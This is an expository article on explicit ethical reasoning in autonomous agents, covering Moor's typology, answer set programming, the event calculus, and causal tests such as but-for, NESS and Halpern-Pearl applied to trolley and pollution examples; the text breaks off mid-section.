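# Explicit ethical reasoning in autonomous agents: logical architectures, causation and responsibility

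## What an explicit ethical agent is

An explicit ethical agent is a machine that represents ethical principles and reasons from them to determine what it or another agent may do. An ethical principle here is a general rule that sorts actions into permissible and impermissible. Machine ethics, the field that studies such machines, lies between philosophy and computer science and took shape in the 2000s. Much of its work uses formal logic. A programmer writes down facts, causal laws and principles, and a reasoning program works out what follows from them.

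The usual test case is the runaway trolley, which goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley is heading for five workmen. A bystander can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In a second version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing an onlooker off a bridge into its path. People tend to accept throwing the switch and to reject the push, although both kill one person to save five.

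A machine at the switch would first need facts. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, list them for their version: five people on the fourth section of the main track, one on the third section of the side track, an onlooker on the bridge, and the trolley at the start of the line. The machine also needs predictions, such as where the trolley goes if the switch moves, and some account of causes, to tell which deaths its action would cause and which it would prevent. It needs values, such as that each death is bad and five are worse than one. To reach a verdict, it also needs a principle, such as "choose the action with the best total outcome", which favours moving the switch, or "never cause a death", which rules it out.

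### Moor's four kinds of agent

A programmer could skip all of this and store only the instruction to throw the switch. The machine would then behave the same way in this one case without doing any ethical reasoning. The philosopher James Moor provides the standard terms for this difference in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

An ethical-impact agent is a machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time, and so do the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are the cash machine, which has to pay out the right amount, and the cockpit device that warns a pilot of a collision. An implicit unethical agent has vices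 built in instead, like a computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam.

Explicit ethical agents apply general principles to different situations and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor had to use a fictional example, Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three ranked laws before they act: do not harm humans or let them come to harm, obey humans, and protect yourself. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also make ethical judgements, but they have consciousness, intentionality and free will as well. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit ethical agents because they would be interesting and useful, whereas full ethical agents might be too sophisticated ever to exist. The typology is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

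Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and he accepted as explicit a machine that merely acts as if it had general principles. That standard would include a trained neural network. Logic-based research uses a narrower definition, which the computer scientist Louise Dennis states as a function in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. The function takes a description of the situation, an "ethical encoding" (the rules or the values) and the available actions, and it returns the set of actions that the reasoner recommends or allows. A designer can then change the encoding without changing the rest. Dennis admits that some cases remain hard to classify, such as a machine that learns by itself how to earn a reward designed by a person.

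### A stricter line between implicit and explicit

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, wanted a distinction that courts and regulators could use. They object that Moor's test depends on a machine's internal logic, which is often too complex and opaque to inspect. They use "ethical" to refer to a concrete set of expectations that people have of the machine, and do not ask whether it implements an ethical theory. An agent meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate it, and explicitly if people depend on the agent's own decisions, which they cannot fully predict, to get the right result.

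Their example is a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the maker can prove that the robot will never push the toddler down the stairs, the robot is implicitly ethical, and a failure is a product defect, like a toaster electrocuting its owner. If the maker cannot prove this, but the best available theory of the robot's behaviour classifies the push as wrong, the robot is a candidate for explicit ethical agency.

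The formal version starts from the set A of actions available to the machine at a given moment. Outside observers regard a subset G_β as permitted. G_α is the subset that counts as permitted for the machine, or in practice for its developer. Which actions count as ethically equivalent is also defined separately for the observers and the machine. Another set, C, contains the actions that would count as evidence of a malfunction. Observers regard no action in C as permitted, and they regard any action they consider equivalent to a permitted one as permitted too.

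A machine is implicitly ethical if:

- observers regard all the actions in G_α as ethically equivalent;
- every action outside G_α is a malfunction (A \ G_α = C);
- G_α is a subset of G_β.

It is explicitly ethical if:

- whenever x is in G_α and observers regard y as equivalent to x, y is in G_α as well;
- whenever x is in G_β and the machine regards y as equivalent to x, y is in G_β as well;
- some action is wrong without being a malfunction, so that (A \ G_β) \ C is not empty.

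No machine can be both. If G_α lies inside G_β, then every action outside G_β is also outside G_α and therefore belongs to C, so no action satisfies the last condition.

To test these definitions on the trolley problem, suppose that observers and machine agree that throwing the switch is permitted and refraining is not, and that neither treats the two as equivalent. If the maker guarantees that the machine will never refrain, C contains refraining and the machine is implicitly ethical. If the maker withdraws the guarantee, C is empty and the machine is explicitly ethical, even though its program is unchanged. The label therefore depends partly on what the maker can promise. This is useful to a lawyer choosing between product liability and a standard of due care, but it differs from how engineers use the term. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues class a machine that receives a table of utilities and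 picks the largest total as only implicitly ethical. They say the same of a formally verified system by Dennis, Slavkovik and others, which Dennis presents as explicit ethical reasoning. That work includes an unmanned aircraft that chooses the least bad emergency manoeuvre. Under the strict definition, an agent proven always to comply would not count as explicitly ethical. The logical systems that follow are explicit in the older sense, in that they contain a principle and derive a verdict from it.

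### Choosing and judging

An agent can use such a verdict to choose an action that a principle permits, or to judge whether another agent's behaviour was acceptable. ETHICAA's *Éthique et agents autonomes* (2018), the white paper of a French research project, describes a framework that yields either a plan of action or an assessment of someone else's conduct. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, criticised earlier designs for considering mainly the single agent and leaving out the others around it. In the model of *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, each agent judges the others, forms an image of how ethically each one behaves, and uses these images when it cooperates. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, want artificial agents to attribute responsibility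 for their own actions or for those of others.

Judging other agents adds difficulties because, as ETHICAA points out, agents perceive different things. One may miss a consequence that another notices, or notice it but weigh it differently, so the same situation is a dilemma for one and not the other. The judge may also hold different values from the agent it judges.

### The good and the right

The ethical theories that could supply a machine's principle fall roughly into two families. Consequentialist theories judge an action by its results. The best known is utilitarianism, which requires the action that produces the greatest total good. Deontological theories judge the action itself. For example, lying is wrong even when it turns out well, and a doctor should follow the profession's code. Mixed theories include the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harm as a side effect but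 never as a means.

The distinction between a theory of the good and a theory of the right cuts across this one. A theory of the good states what has value, for instance people's well-being, their rights, or virtues such as courage. A theory of the right states which action to take, given those values and the circumstances. Two agents can share a theory of the good but have different theories of the right. Suppose both agree that one action does 10 units of good and 3 of harm, and that another does 2 units of good and no harm. An agent that maximises the good picks the first action, and an agent that minimises harm picks the second.

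ETHICAA notes that a consequentialist theory needs a theory of the good, since it tells the agent to promote that good, whereas a purely deontological rule such as "never lie" can do without one. Authors differ on where the theory of the good ends and the theory of the right begins. In *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, the theory of the good covers moral rules as well as values. Separating the two theories lets a programmer change one without changing the other. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) builds on this separation with a framework of four models.

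### Rules that allow exceptions

Most ethical rules have exceptions, which classical logic handles poorly because adding premises never removes a conclusion. In everyday reasoning, though, we withdraw conclusions when we learn more. Berreby and colleagues give the example of a bird, which we assume can fly until we learn that it is a penguin. They observe that we similarly judge theft to be wrong by default, but that extenuating circumstances can overturn the judgement. A logic in which new information can force the withdrawal of a conclusion is called non-monotonic.

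Answer set programming is a practical form of it. A program for the theft case could contain two rules:

    wrong(X) ← theft(X), not excused(X).
    excused(X) ← lifesaving(X).

The arrow means "if", and "not excused(X)" holds when the program cannot derive that X is excused. Given only the fact that act t is a theft, the program derives that t is wrong. If we add the fact that t was lifesaving, the second rule yields an excuse, which blocks the first rule. The program then no longer derives that t is wrong, even though the rules have not changed.

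A program called a solver finds these conclusions by testing candidate sets. For each candidate, it deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts, removes the remaining "not" conditions, and computes the smallest set that satisfies the rules that are left. If this set matches the candidate, the candidate is an answer set. If all we know is that t is a theft, the candidate {theft, wrong} passes. The candidate {theft, excused} fails because no rule left after the deletion supports the excuse, so an act cannot be excused without grounds. A set of rules may have several answer sets. The rules "throw ← not refrain" and "refrain ← not throw" have two, one for each option. A solver can therefore list every course of action so that each can be assessed against a principle.

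The special "not" is risky because a circumstance the machine has failed to detect has the same effect as one that does not exist. For example, the machine will classify a thief with a good excuse as guilty if nobody entered the excuse.

### The trolley in two equations

Logic programs are one way to write down a situation. Another is the structural causal model, a set of variables with an equation for each dependent variable that fixes its value from the others. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, reduce the trolley to variables that are either true or false. Let a₁ stand for throwing the switch, c₁ for the death of the one person and c₂ for the deaths of the five. The equations are:

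    c₁ := a₁
    c₂ := ¬a₁

If the agent throws the switch, the one dies; otherwise, the five die. The sign ":=" shows the direction from cause to effect. Lindner and colleagues assign a utility of −1 if the one dies and +1 if not, and −5 if the five die and +5 if not. Throwing the switch then scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so a utilitarian machine must throw it.

The reasoner can use the equations to answer "what if" questions as well as to add up deaths. It does this through an intervention, which replaces the equation for a variable with a fixed value and recomputes everything that depends on that variable. Suppose the agent throws the switch, but we set c₁ to false, as if the person on the side track had jumped clear. c₁ does not appear in the second equation, so the five still survive, which shows that their rescue did not depend on that person's death.

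In the bridge version, by contrast, the trolley's collision with the onlooker saves the five. Let h mean that the trolley hits the onlooker, with h := push, and let c₂ mean that the five die, with c₂ := ¬h. If h is forced to be false after the push, the five die. Both cases have the same number of deaths, so a machine that only counted deaths would treat them alike, but the equations show a difference that many people consider morally important.

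### Where the approach came from

The journalist Mitchell Waldrop coined the term "machine ethics" in 1987, but researchers first met to discuss how to build ethical machines at a symposium in autumn 2005. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson soon had a program that generalised an ethical principle from example judgements in a narrow domain. Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote logic programs for the trolley cases. Their programs used hard constraints to exclude forbidden actions, then discarded the options with worse consequences.

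Berreby and colleagues pointed out that the programmer of those trolley programs had already done the moral reasoning, by labelling the killing as intentional in the rule for the push and unintentional in the rule for the switch. As a result, every new variant of the story needed a new program. They proposed an ethics-free model of the world with the ethical rules in a separate layer on top, so that the machine would derive whether a killing was intentional. Their laboratory in Paris was part of ETHICAA, a project that brought together computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists from French universities, the national aerospace research centre and a software company. The project tried its models on toy dilemmas like the trolley problem and then on more realistic cases such as high-frequency bidding.

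HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that checks an action against several ethical principles. Researchers at the University of Freiburg and the Danish Technical University developed it and connected it to a talking robot, IMMANUEL. In the trolley case, the principles give different verdicts. The utilitarian principle forbids doing nothing, while another permits both choices because it rejects an option only if an alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. Lindner and colleagues see an advantage in using several principles, because a plan that passes them is likely to be acceptable to more people, and the robot can hesitate and ask a human when they conflict.

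Researchers wanted principles in explicit form so that they could compare theories and so that people could inspect a machine's reasons. ETHICAA chose explicit reasoning over ethics by design because it allows a machine to give an operator arguments for a decision, and IMMANUEL can report which condition of a principle an action fails. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues are sceptical of such reasons as evidence. Different ethical theories often recommend the same action, so a machine could produce a respectable justification that had nothing to do with how it reached its decision. This is a serious problem for a system that learns its behaviour and adds explanations afterwards. It is less serious for HERA, which reaches its verdict by checking the stated principle, because a reader can repeat the check, although the reader still has to trust the equations and utilities entered by hand.

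Müller (2020) raises a more basic objection in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, doubting that there is a consistent notion of "machine ethics" at all. In the weak versions, "having an ethics" means something we would not normally consider enough, since it may involve no reflection and perhaps not even action. The strong versions require genuine moral agents, and there may be none at present. The logical systems clearly belong on the weak side. ETHICAA acknowledges this, stating that a value in a program is a computable simplification and that in no case will the machine itself be "moral" or "ethical". Müller's objection therefore counts against calling these programs moral agents, but it leaves open whether they derive the right verdicts from the facts and principles they contain. Whether anyone can codify ethics well enough to supply those principles is a separate question.

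## Predicting what an action will lead to

A machine cannot apply a principle such as "never cause a death" until it has worked out what would happen if it acted. In the 2017 framework of Berreby and colleagues, this prediction is the first of four stages, each with its own model. The models work with fluents and events. Fluents are facts about the world that can change over time, such as "the trolley is on the main track", and events are what changes them.

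| Model | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Action model | the actions performed, the initial facts, and the preconditions and effects of events | an event trace: the events that occur and the fluents that hold at each moment |
| Causal model | the event trace and the same description of events | a causal trace: which events and fluents led to which others |
| Model of the good | the values or rights at stake, and how events affect them | a good or bad weight for each event |
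| Model of the right | the causal trace, the weights if the principle needs them, and any duties or prohibitions | a verdict of permissible or impermissible for each action |

The whole framework is F = ⟨A, C, G, R⟩, and an action is permissible if the four models together entail that it is.

The first two models contain no ethics because they describe the world only in terms of fluents, events, preconditions and effects. A death is just the fluent "alive" becoming false, and nothing in these models marks it as bad. Two ethical theories can therefore start from the same prediction, and any disagreement between them must come from the other two models. Choosing which facts to include still takes judgement, because ethical principles applied later can't account for a fact the programmer left out. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues,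 2022) gives the example of an agent deciding whether to make a vaccine compulsory. The ethical question changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and changes again if most of those people belong to one ethnic group.

The separation makes it possible to change the definition of the good without changing the predictions, as an example from the 2017 paper shows. A doctor has three experimental treatments. Out of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The rest stay as they are. If the good is defined as being helpful, each cure counts for a treatment and each death against it. The totals are −5, 5 and 20, so a machine that maximises the good must choose Gamma. If the good is instead defined as respect for the right to life, each death still counts against a treatment, but every patient whose right it does not violate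 counts in its favour, including those it leaves unchanged. The totals become 60, 50 and 40, so the same machine, using the same predictions, must choose Alpha.

### The event engine

The action model uses an adapted form of the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and their effects that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. The programmer enters the initial facts, the preconditions and effects of each event, and a list of automatic events, which need no agent to perform them. A fixed set of rules, the same for every story, then computes what happens at each moment. In simplified notation, three of them are:

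    true(F,T,S) ← starts(E,F,T−1,S).
    true(F,T,S) ← true(F,T−1,S), not ended(F,T−1,S), not momentary(F).
    happens(U,T,S) ← ready(U,T,S), automatic(U).

The first rule states that a fluent F is true at time T if some event E made it true one moment earlier. The second rule, the law of inertia, states that a true fluent stays true unless an event ends it. The third makes an automatic event U happen as soon as all its preconditions hold. A similar rule for actions also requires an agent to perform them.

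Without inertia, the programmer would have to list everything that each event leaves unchanged, for example that throwing the switch does not move the onlooker off the bridge. The "not" in the second rule means the same as in the theft program, so a fluent persists as long as the program cannot derive that something ended it. Some fluents, such as the trolley's position, are exempt from inertia and last only one moment. Otherwise, the trolley would remain on every section of track it had passed.

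S stands for a simulation. The engine can run several simulations of the same story side by side, each with a different action, and compare the results. The table shows three such simulations of the trolley problem, using the rules and layout of the 2015 program by Berreby and colleagues.

| Time | Throw the switch | Push the onlooker | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | trolley goes to side section 0 | onlooker lands on main section 2; trolley goes to main section 1 | trolley goes to main section 1 |
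| 1 | trolley goes to side section 1 | trolley goes to main section 2 | trolley goes to main section 2 |
| 2 | trolley goes to side section 2 | crash kills the onlooker and stops the trolley | trolley goes to main section 3 |
| 3 | trolley goes to side section 3 | | trolley goes to main section 4 |
| 4 | crash kills the one person | | crash kills the five |

The only direct effects of throwing the switch are that the trolley leaves the main track and enters the side track. The death comes four steps later from the crash, an automatic event that occurs when the trolley and a person are on the same section. To model a variant with an empty side track, the programmer deletes one initial fact without changing the switch.

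In the published trace for the switch, the trolley is still on the main track at time 0, so the automatic event that moves it forward happens at the same moment as the switch. At time 1 the trolley is therefore on both the side track and section 1 of the main track. It does not go on to kill all six people, because the trace lists its next movement along the main track as "overtaken", meaning that another event had priority. The verdict is still the intended one, but the event calculus itself does not stop an object from being in two places at once, so the programmer has to rule that out.

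### Two shortcuts

Earlier programs avoided most of this work. Pereira and Saptawijaya's trolley program used the labels "intentional" and "unintentional" instead. Berreby and colleagues object that the rule for the push requires only that a human stops the train and that someone dies. That condition doesn't involve intention, so another programmer could give it the opposite label. The program also hard-codes the killing as the action's outcome instead of inferring it, which leaves no chain of causes for assessing responsibility. In *Modeling morality using logic programming* (2016), Pereira and Saptawijaya continued to model several trolley cases with constraints and preferences.

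Other programs make the death a direct effect of the action, so that "throw the switch" includes "kills one person". Sarmiento and colleagues point out that this makes the action bad in itself, like shooting someone. A principle that forbids intrinsically bad acts would then rule out throwing the switch, and also doing nothing, since that option now includes five deaths. Both prohibitions would result from how the programmer encoded the scenario.

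The 2017 framework still has part of this problem. In the treatment example, the effects of giving Alpha include a "negative impact" on 20 patients, which an automatic event then turns into deaths. The deaths are one step removed from the action, but the programmer still had to write them in because the program contains no medical knowledge to derive them from. The engine improves on a label only to the extent that someone describes how the action leads to the outcome.

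The second shortcut is to compare the first state with the last and attribute every difference to the agent. This works for the plain trolley problem because only the agent acts. Sarmiento and colleagues add a hitman, who shoots one of the people before the trolley changes track. If the victim is the person on the side track, that person is alive in the first state and dead in the last, so the comparison attributes the death to whoever threw the switch. An event trace records the shot separately, as the event that ended the fluent "alive" before the trolley arrived.

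The trace alone may not be enough, because the crash still occurs. In the 2015 program, a fluent is a consequence of an event if it is among the event's effects and holds at the next moment. The victim is not alive after the crash, so the program would list the death as a consequence of both the shot and the crash. Sarmiento and colleagues avoid this by recording only actual effects, meaning those that were not already true:

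    actualEff(E, S) = { l : l ∈ eff(e) for some e ∈ E, and l ∉ S }

Here E is the set of events that occur together, S is the state just before them, and eff(e) lists the effects the programmer assigned to event e. The paper's everyday example is an agent who presses a switch to turn on a light that is already on. The agent has acted, but the action did not have its usual effect. Similarly, a trolley that hits a dead body has no actual effect on whether that person is alive.

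### Omissions and simultaneous events

The first version of the engine allowed only one action, at time 0, and at most one automatic event at each moment. In 2018, Berreby and colleagues extended it to plans with one action at each moment. They also added omissions, because we blame people who choose not to rescue a drowning child.

In this model, an omission is an event tied to a particular action. It occurs when the action is possible, no other event takes priority over it, and the agent does not perform it. Someone who cannot reach the water therefore does not omit to rescue a drowning child. An omission leaves the world as it was, but the model assigns it causal effects opposite to those of the action. Omitting to turn off a light, for example, counts as causing the light to stay on. A causal chain can therefore include a failure to act.

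The definition has awkward results. A person who stands still omits every action available at that moment, so one idle step can contain many omissions. To keep the same omission from repeating, the engine also treats an action as impossible just after the agent has omitted it. A bystander who hesitates for one step must then wait another step before acting.

Each choice opens an alternative course of events, which the program explores in a new simulation. In one example, Paul finds an injured driver at a car wreck, gives first aid, takes the driver to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. If Paul omits the first aid, the driver dies and the later actions never become possible. If he omits only the call, the driver recovers partially. Muscle rehabilitation then becomes possible and can still lead to full recovery. The program builds a tree of these alternatives, and some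 tests of causation compare its branches.

In *ACE modular framework for computational ethics* (2021), Bourgne and colleagues developed the design into the Action-Causality-Ethics (ACE) framework. Its action model allows several agents and simultaneous events. ACE also separates general rules from domain-specific knowledge and specifies what information each ethical principle needs beyond the course of events. The principles can assess whole plans as well as single actions.

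Sarmiento and colleagues, who use ACE, define simultaneous events formally. If S_t is the state at time t and E_t is the set of all events that occur then, the next state is

    S_{t+1} = S_t ▷ E_t

where ▷ adds the actual effects of the events and removes whatever contradicts them. Two events interfere if their effects contradict each other, for example if one opens a valve that the other closes, and a priority order can then decide between them. A course of events is valid if it meets three conditions. Every event has its preconditions satisfied, no two events in the same set are ranked one above the other, and every event whose triggering conditions hold takes place unless one with higher priority displaces it.

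The running example has two automated factories upstream of a village, one making speakers and the other medicines. Both start production at time 0. At time 1 both produce wastewater, and because the plant that normally treats the medicine factory's waste is broken, either factory's wastewater is enough to trigger a discharge into the lake. At time 2 the pollution is over the limit, which automatically shuts down the drinking-water plant, and at time 3 the village has no water. An engine that allowed only one action at a time would have to start one factory first, and that arbitrary order could affect which factory is blamed. With simultaneous actions, the trace contains both starts, and the causal model is used to determine which of them caused the harm.

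### Other languages for describing change

Berreby and colleagues chose the event calculus partly because it distinguishes fluents, which are conditions that hold, from events, which occur. Structural causal models, such as the two trolley equations, represent both as variables, which makes it hard to distinguish a condition from a change, or an action from an omission.

The situation calculus, an older logic of action, does make these distinctions. It identifies a situation by the sequence of actions that led to it, so the switch and the push lead to two different situations from the same starting point. This makes alternatives easy to represent. The event calculus has a single timeline, so Berreby and colleagues had to add the simulation index S to represent alternatives. But the event calculus has explicit times and handles automatic events easily. Batusov and Soutchanski, who defined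 causation in the situation calculus, concluded that they would need explicit time, concurrent actions and agentless "natural actions" to model the standard philosophical examples faithfully. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023) names the situation calculus as the main setting for recent research on systems with infinitely many possible states, whereas most work on planning assumes a finite number.

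Planning languages also describe actions by their preconditions and effects, but planners usually start from a goal and search for actions that reach it. The program in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) searches this way but uses only actions whose results pass an ethical test, so adding an action with an unacceptable result to the available actions produces no new plans.

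The best-known planning language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Sarmiento and colleagues wanted to build on it because it is mature and has a large community, but its deterministic core does not allow simultaneous events. An extension, PDDL+, allows them but is designed for actions that take time. Another language, C, is designed for actions with uncertain results. Sarmiento and colleagues therefore defined a language halfway between PDDL and PDDL+ and translated it into answer set programming.

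### Discrete time and certain effects

These engines assume that time advances in steps and that the same events in the same state always have the same effects. *Answer Set Programming for Flexible Payroll Management* (2024), which applies the event calculus to pay rules, explains that the discrete version treats events as instantaneous. This version therefore suits systems in which the duration of events is unimportant. A programmer can divide a slow process into steps, like the trolley's sections of track, but the engines still cannot represent gradual braking or two events half a step apart.

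Fluents that are only true or false lose information too. In the factory story, one discharge brings the pollution to the limit and two bring it to twice the limit. The program has a single fluent for being over the limit, so it cannot distinguish these levels. Some versions of the event calculus allow numerical fluents, which would solve this problem.

A model in which actions have deterministic effects cannot represent risk. The doctor's treatments are uncertain, but the 2017 program turns their success rates into fixed results, so Beta always cures 30 patients out of 100 and kills 25. The program cannot represent a single patient with a 25 per cent chance of dying, or a group in which anywhere from 10 to 40 people might die. Some other designs for ethical machines assign probabilities to each action's possible outcomes, and *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) addresses planning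 under uncertainty.

An agent can also be wrong about the facts even when the causal rules are certain. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) models this case to assess lies. It replaces the event engine with causal rules without loops, so a decision and a list of facts together determine every consequence. The program applies the rules once to the agent's beliefs to get the expected consequences, and once to the true facts to get the actual ones.

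The example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo, a prisoner, believes that his comrade Ramon is hiding at his family's house, and tells his captors that Ramon is at the cemetery. Given Pablo's beliefs, the rules predict that the captors will search the cemetery, find nobody and harm Pablo for lying. Ramon is in fact at the cemetery, and given that fact, the same rules predict that the captors will kill him. The program treats anything missing from a list of facts as false, so it cannot represent Pablo being unsure where Ramon is.

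## Deciding whether an action caused an outcome

An event trace lists what happened at each moment. To apply a principle such as "never cause a death", a machine also has to work out which of those events caused the death. Philosophers call this relation between a particular event and a particular outcome actual causation. It differs from general causation, as in "speeding causes accidents", which can be true whether or not speeding contributed to today's accident.

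In everyday speech, "the cause" of an injury often means whoever is to blame for it. The legal scholar Richard Wright argued in 1985 that lawyers also confuse causation with blame, and he split the analysis of legal responsibility into three stages. The court first identifies conduct that could make the defendant liable, for example because it was intentional, negligent or hazardous. It then determines whether that conduct contributed to the injury. Finally, it decides whether other causes of the injury reduce or remove the defendant's liability. In Wright's view, only the second stage is entirely factual, because the other two involve policy choices.

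Sarmiento and colleagues want a machine's causal model to carry out only the second stage. In their story of the two factories, one makes a product that saves lives and the other does not, and one might have a permit for its discharges while the other has none. These facts matter for judging the factories, but not for determining whose wastewater cut off the village's supply. If they influenced the list of causes, two ethical theories could no longer start from the same list.

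### The but-for test

Lawyers commonly use the but-for test for the second stage, under which an act caused an injury if and only if the injury would not have happened without the act. Sarmiento and colleagues note that HERA, the library that checks an action against several principles, also relies on this test. A machine can apply it by rerunning the simulation without the act. The test gives the right answer for the plain trolley problem, since the person on the side track survives if nobody throws the switch.

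The but-for test fails in cases of overdetermination, where more than one factor would have been enough to produce the outcome. When the medicine factory and the speaker factory start production at the same moment, the wastewater from either is enough to shut down the drinking-water plant. Without either one, the other would still have caused the shutdown, so by this test neither factory caused the harm.

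In another version, the speaker factory starts first and its discharge brings the pollution to the limit. The medicine factory starts a few hours later. The speaker factory clearly did the damage by itself, but the village would have lost its water even without that factory, so neither factory counts as a cause under the but-for test. Wright calls the simultaneous case duplicative causation and the staggered one preemptive causation. An agent whose only rule was "never be a but-for cause of harm" could take part in any harm that would have happened anyway.

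### The NESS test

Wright proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition caused an outcome if it was a necessary element of a set of actual earlier conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The but-for test requires the act to be necessary for the outcome itself, whereas the NESS test only requires it to be necessary for one set of conditions to be sufficient. The NESS test develops David Hume's 1748 definition of a cause as an object regularly followed by another. Hume then redefined a cause, "in other words", as an object without which the second would never have existed, and the but-for test develops this definition.

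In the pollution story, one sufficient set contains only the speaker factory's wastewater. Another contains the medicine factory's wastewater and the breakdown of the plant that normally treats it. If both factories start together, all these conditions hold and each factory's production is necessary for one of the sets, so both factories are causes.

Critics have argued that logic cannot capture the kind of sufficiency and necessity that Wright meant. Bochman (2018), in *Actual Causality in a Logical Setting*, nevertheless gave a NESS-based definition in a logic called the causal calculus. Sarmiento and colleagues did so for their language of fluents and events, in two steps. The first defines direct causes. An event e at time t is a direct cause of a fluent being true at a later time if:

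- the fluent was not true at t;
- e made it true;
- it stayed true from then until the later time.

A "backing" of a compound condition is a minimal set of true facts that guarantees the condition. The condition "p and q" has one backing, which contains both facts. If both facts are true, "p or q" has two backings, one for each fact. The direct causes of a condition are the events that made the facts in a backing true, excluding any superfluous events. If two simultaneous events have the same effect, each is a direct cause on its own.

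The second step traces the causal chain back to decisions. Whenever a cause is an automatic event, the program looks for the causes of whatever triggered it. The table shows this applied to the simultaneous version.

| Time | Condition to explain | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | the village has no water | the water plant shut down at time 2 |
| 2 | the pollution was over the limit, which triggered the shutdown | the discharge at time 1 |
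| 1 | there was speaker wastewater, or medicine wastewater and a broken treatment plant, which triggered the discharge | the start of speaker production at time 0; the start of medicine production at time 0, together with the earlier breakdown |

The search stops at the two production starts because they are actions, which depend on an agent's choice. It also stops at the breakdown, which the program represents as an event at time −1 because it happened before the story begins. Sarmiento and colleagues list the two starts and the breakdown as a single sufficient set. Under their own definition, these events form two sets, one for each backing, but the list of causes is the same.

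In the staggered version, the medicine factory's wastewater helps trigger a discharge at time 2, but the pollution is already over the limit by then, so this discharge has no actual effect on it. No causal chain leads from the medicine factory to the shutdown, so only the speaker factory is a cause.

Leaving out the time points, the rules for chains in the answer set program look like this:

    ness(E,G) ← direct(E,G).
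    ness(E1,G) ← actual(E1,E2), ness(E2,G).
    actual(E1,E2) ← ness(E1,trigger(E2)), automatic(E2).

Sarmiento and colleagues prove that their translation is sound and complete, meaning that the program derives that an event is a cause exactly when the event meets the definition. This holds provided that each condition is written as a list of alternatives with no redundant ones. They give separate proofs for direct causes, for chains, and for the causes of automatic events. The proofs rule out errors in the translation, but they can't show that the definition is right. Researchers test the definition by comparing it with its rivals on difficult cases.

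### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The most widely used rival comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Like HERA, it uses structural causal models and interventions on their equations. There are several versions. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses the most recent, known as the modified definition. Let X stand for one or more variables with actual values x. Then X = x is a cause of Y = y if three conditions hold:

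- AC1: X = x and Y = y both actually occurred.
- AC2: there is a set W of other variables such that, if we hold W at its actual values and change X to some other values, Y = y no longer holds.
- AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies AC2.

If X is a single variable and W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. Every but-for cause is therefore a cause under the definition, as are some others that are identified by holding part of the situation fixed.

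Suppose two assassins fire at the same moment and both bullets pierce the victim's heart. Let A₁ be true if the first assassin shoots, A₂ if the second shoots, and V if the victim dies, with V := A₁ ∨ A₂ (∨ means "or"). If we change only A₁ to false, the victim still dies from the second bullet, and holding A₂ at its actual value makes no difference. By the same reasoning, neither shot alone satisfies AC2. If we change both, the victim survives, so the cause is the pair of shots. Each shot is only part of a cause, but Halpern repeatedly suggests treating the parts as causes too, and Beckers does the same.

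Now suppose the first assassin is slightly faster, and the victim collapses and so escapes the second bullet. The model needs variables for whether each bullet hits:

    V := BH₁ ∨ BH₂
    BH₁ := A₁
    BH₂ := A₂ ∧ ¬BH₁

According to the last equation, the second bullet hits only if the second assassin shoots and the first bullet doesn't hit. To test the first shot, we hold BH₂ at its actual value, false, and change A₁ to false. Neither bullet then hits and the victim survives, so the first shot is a cause of the death. The second shot fails this test whichever variables we hold at their actual values, because the first bullet hits regardless of what the second assassin does.

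The test of the first shot imagines an odd situation in which only the second assassin fires but the bullet still misses, which contradicts the equation for BH₂. In a 2018 passage quoted by Sarmiento and colleagues, Halpern said that fixing such a variable was "sort of violating the way the world works", and added that he and his colleagues had tried many other definitions. Sarmiento and colleagues reject the approach for this reason, and because its versions differ over which variables may be held fixed, which they compare to a policy choice. A defender can reply that the second bullet did in fact miss, so holding that fact fixed is a way to find out what the first bullet contributed.

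### When not shooting counts as killing

Plain NESS also has a problem. Beckers defines NESS for structural causal models by defining direct causes, much as Sarmiento and colleagues do, and then joining them into paths. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take.

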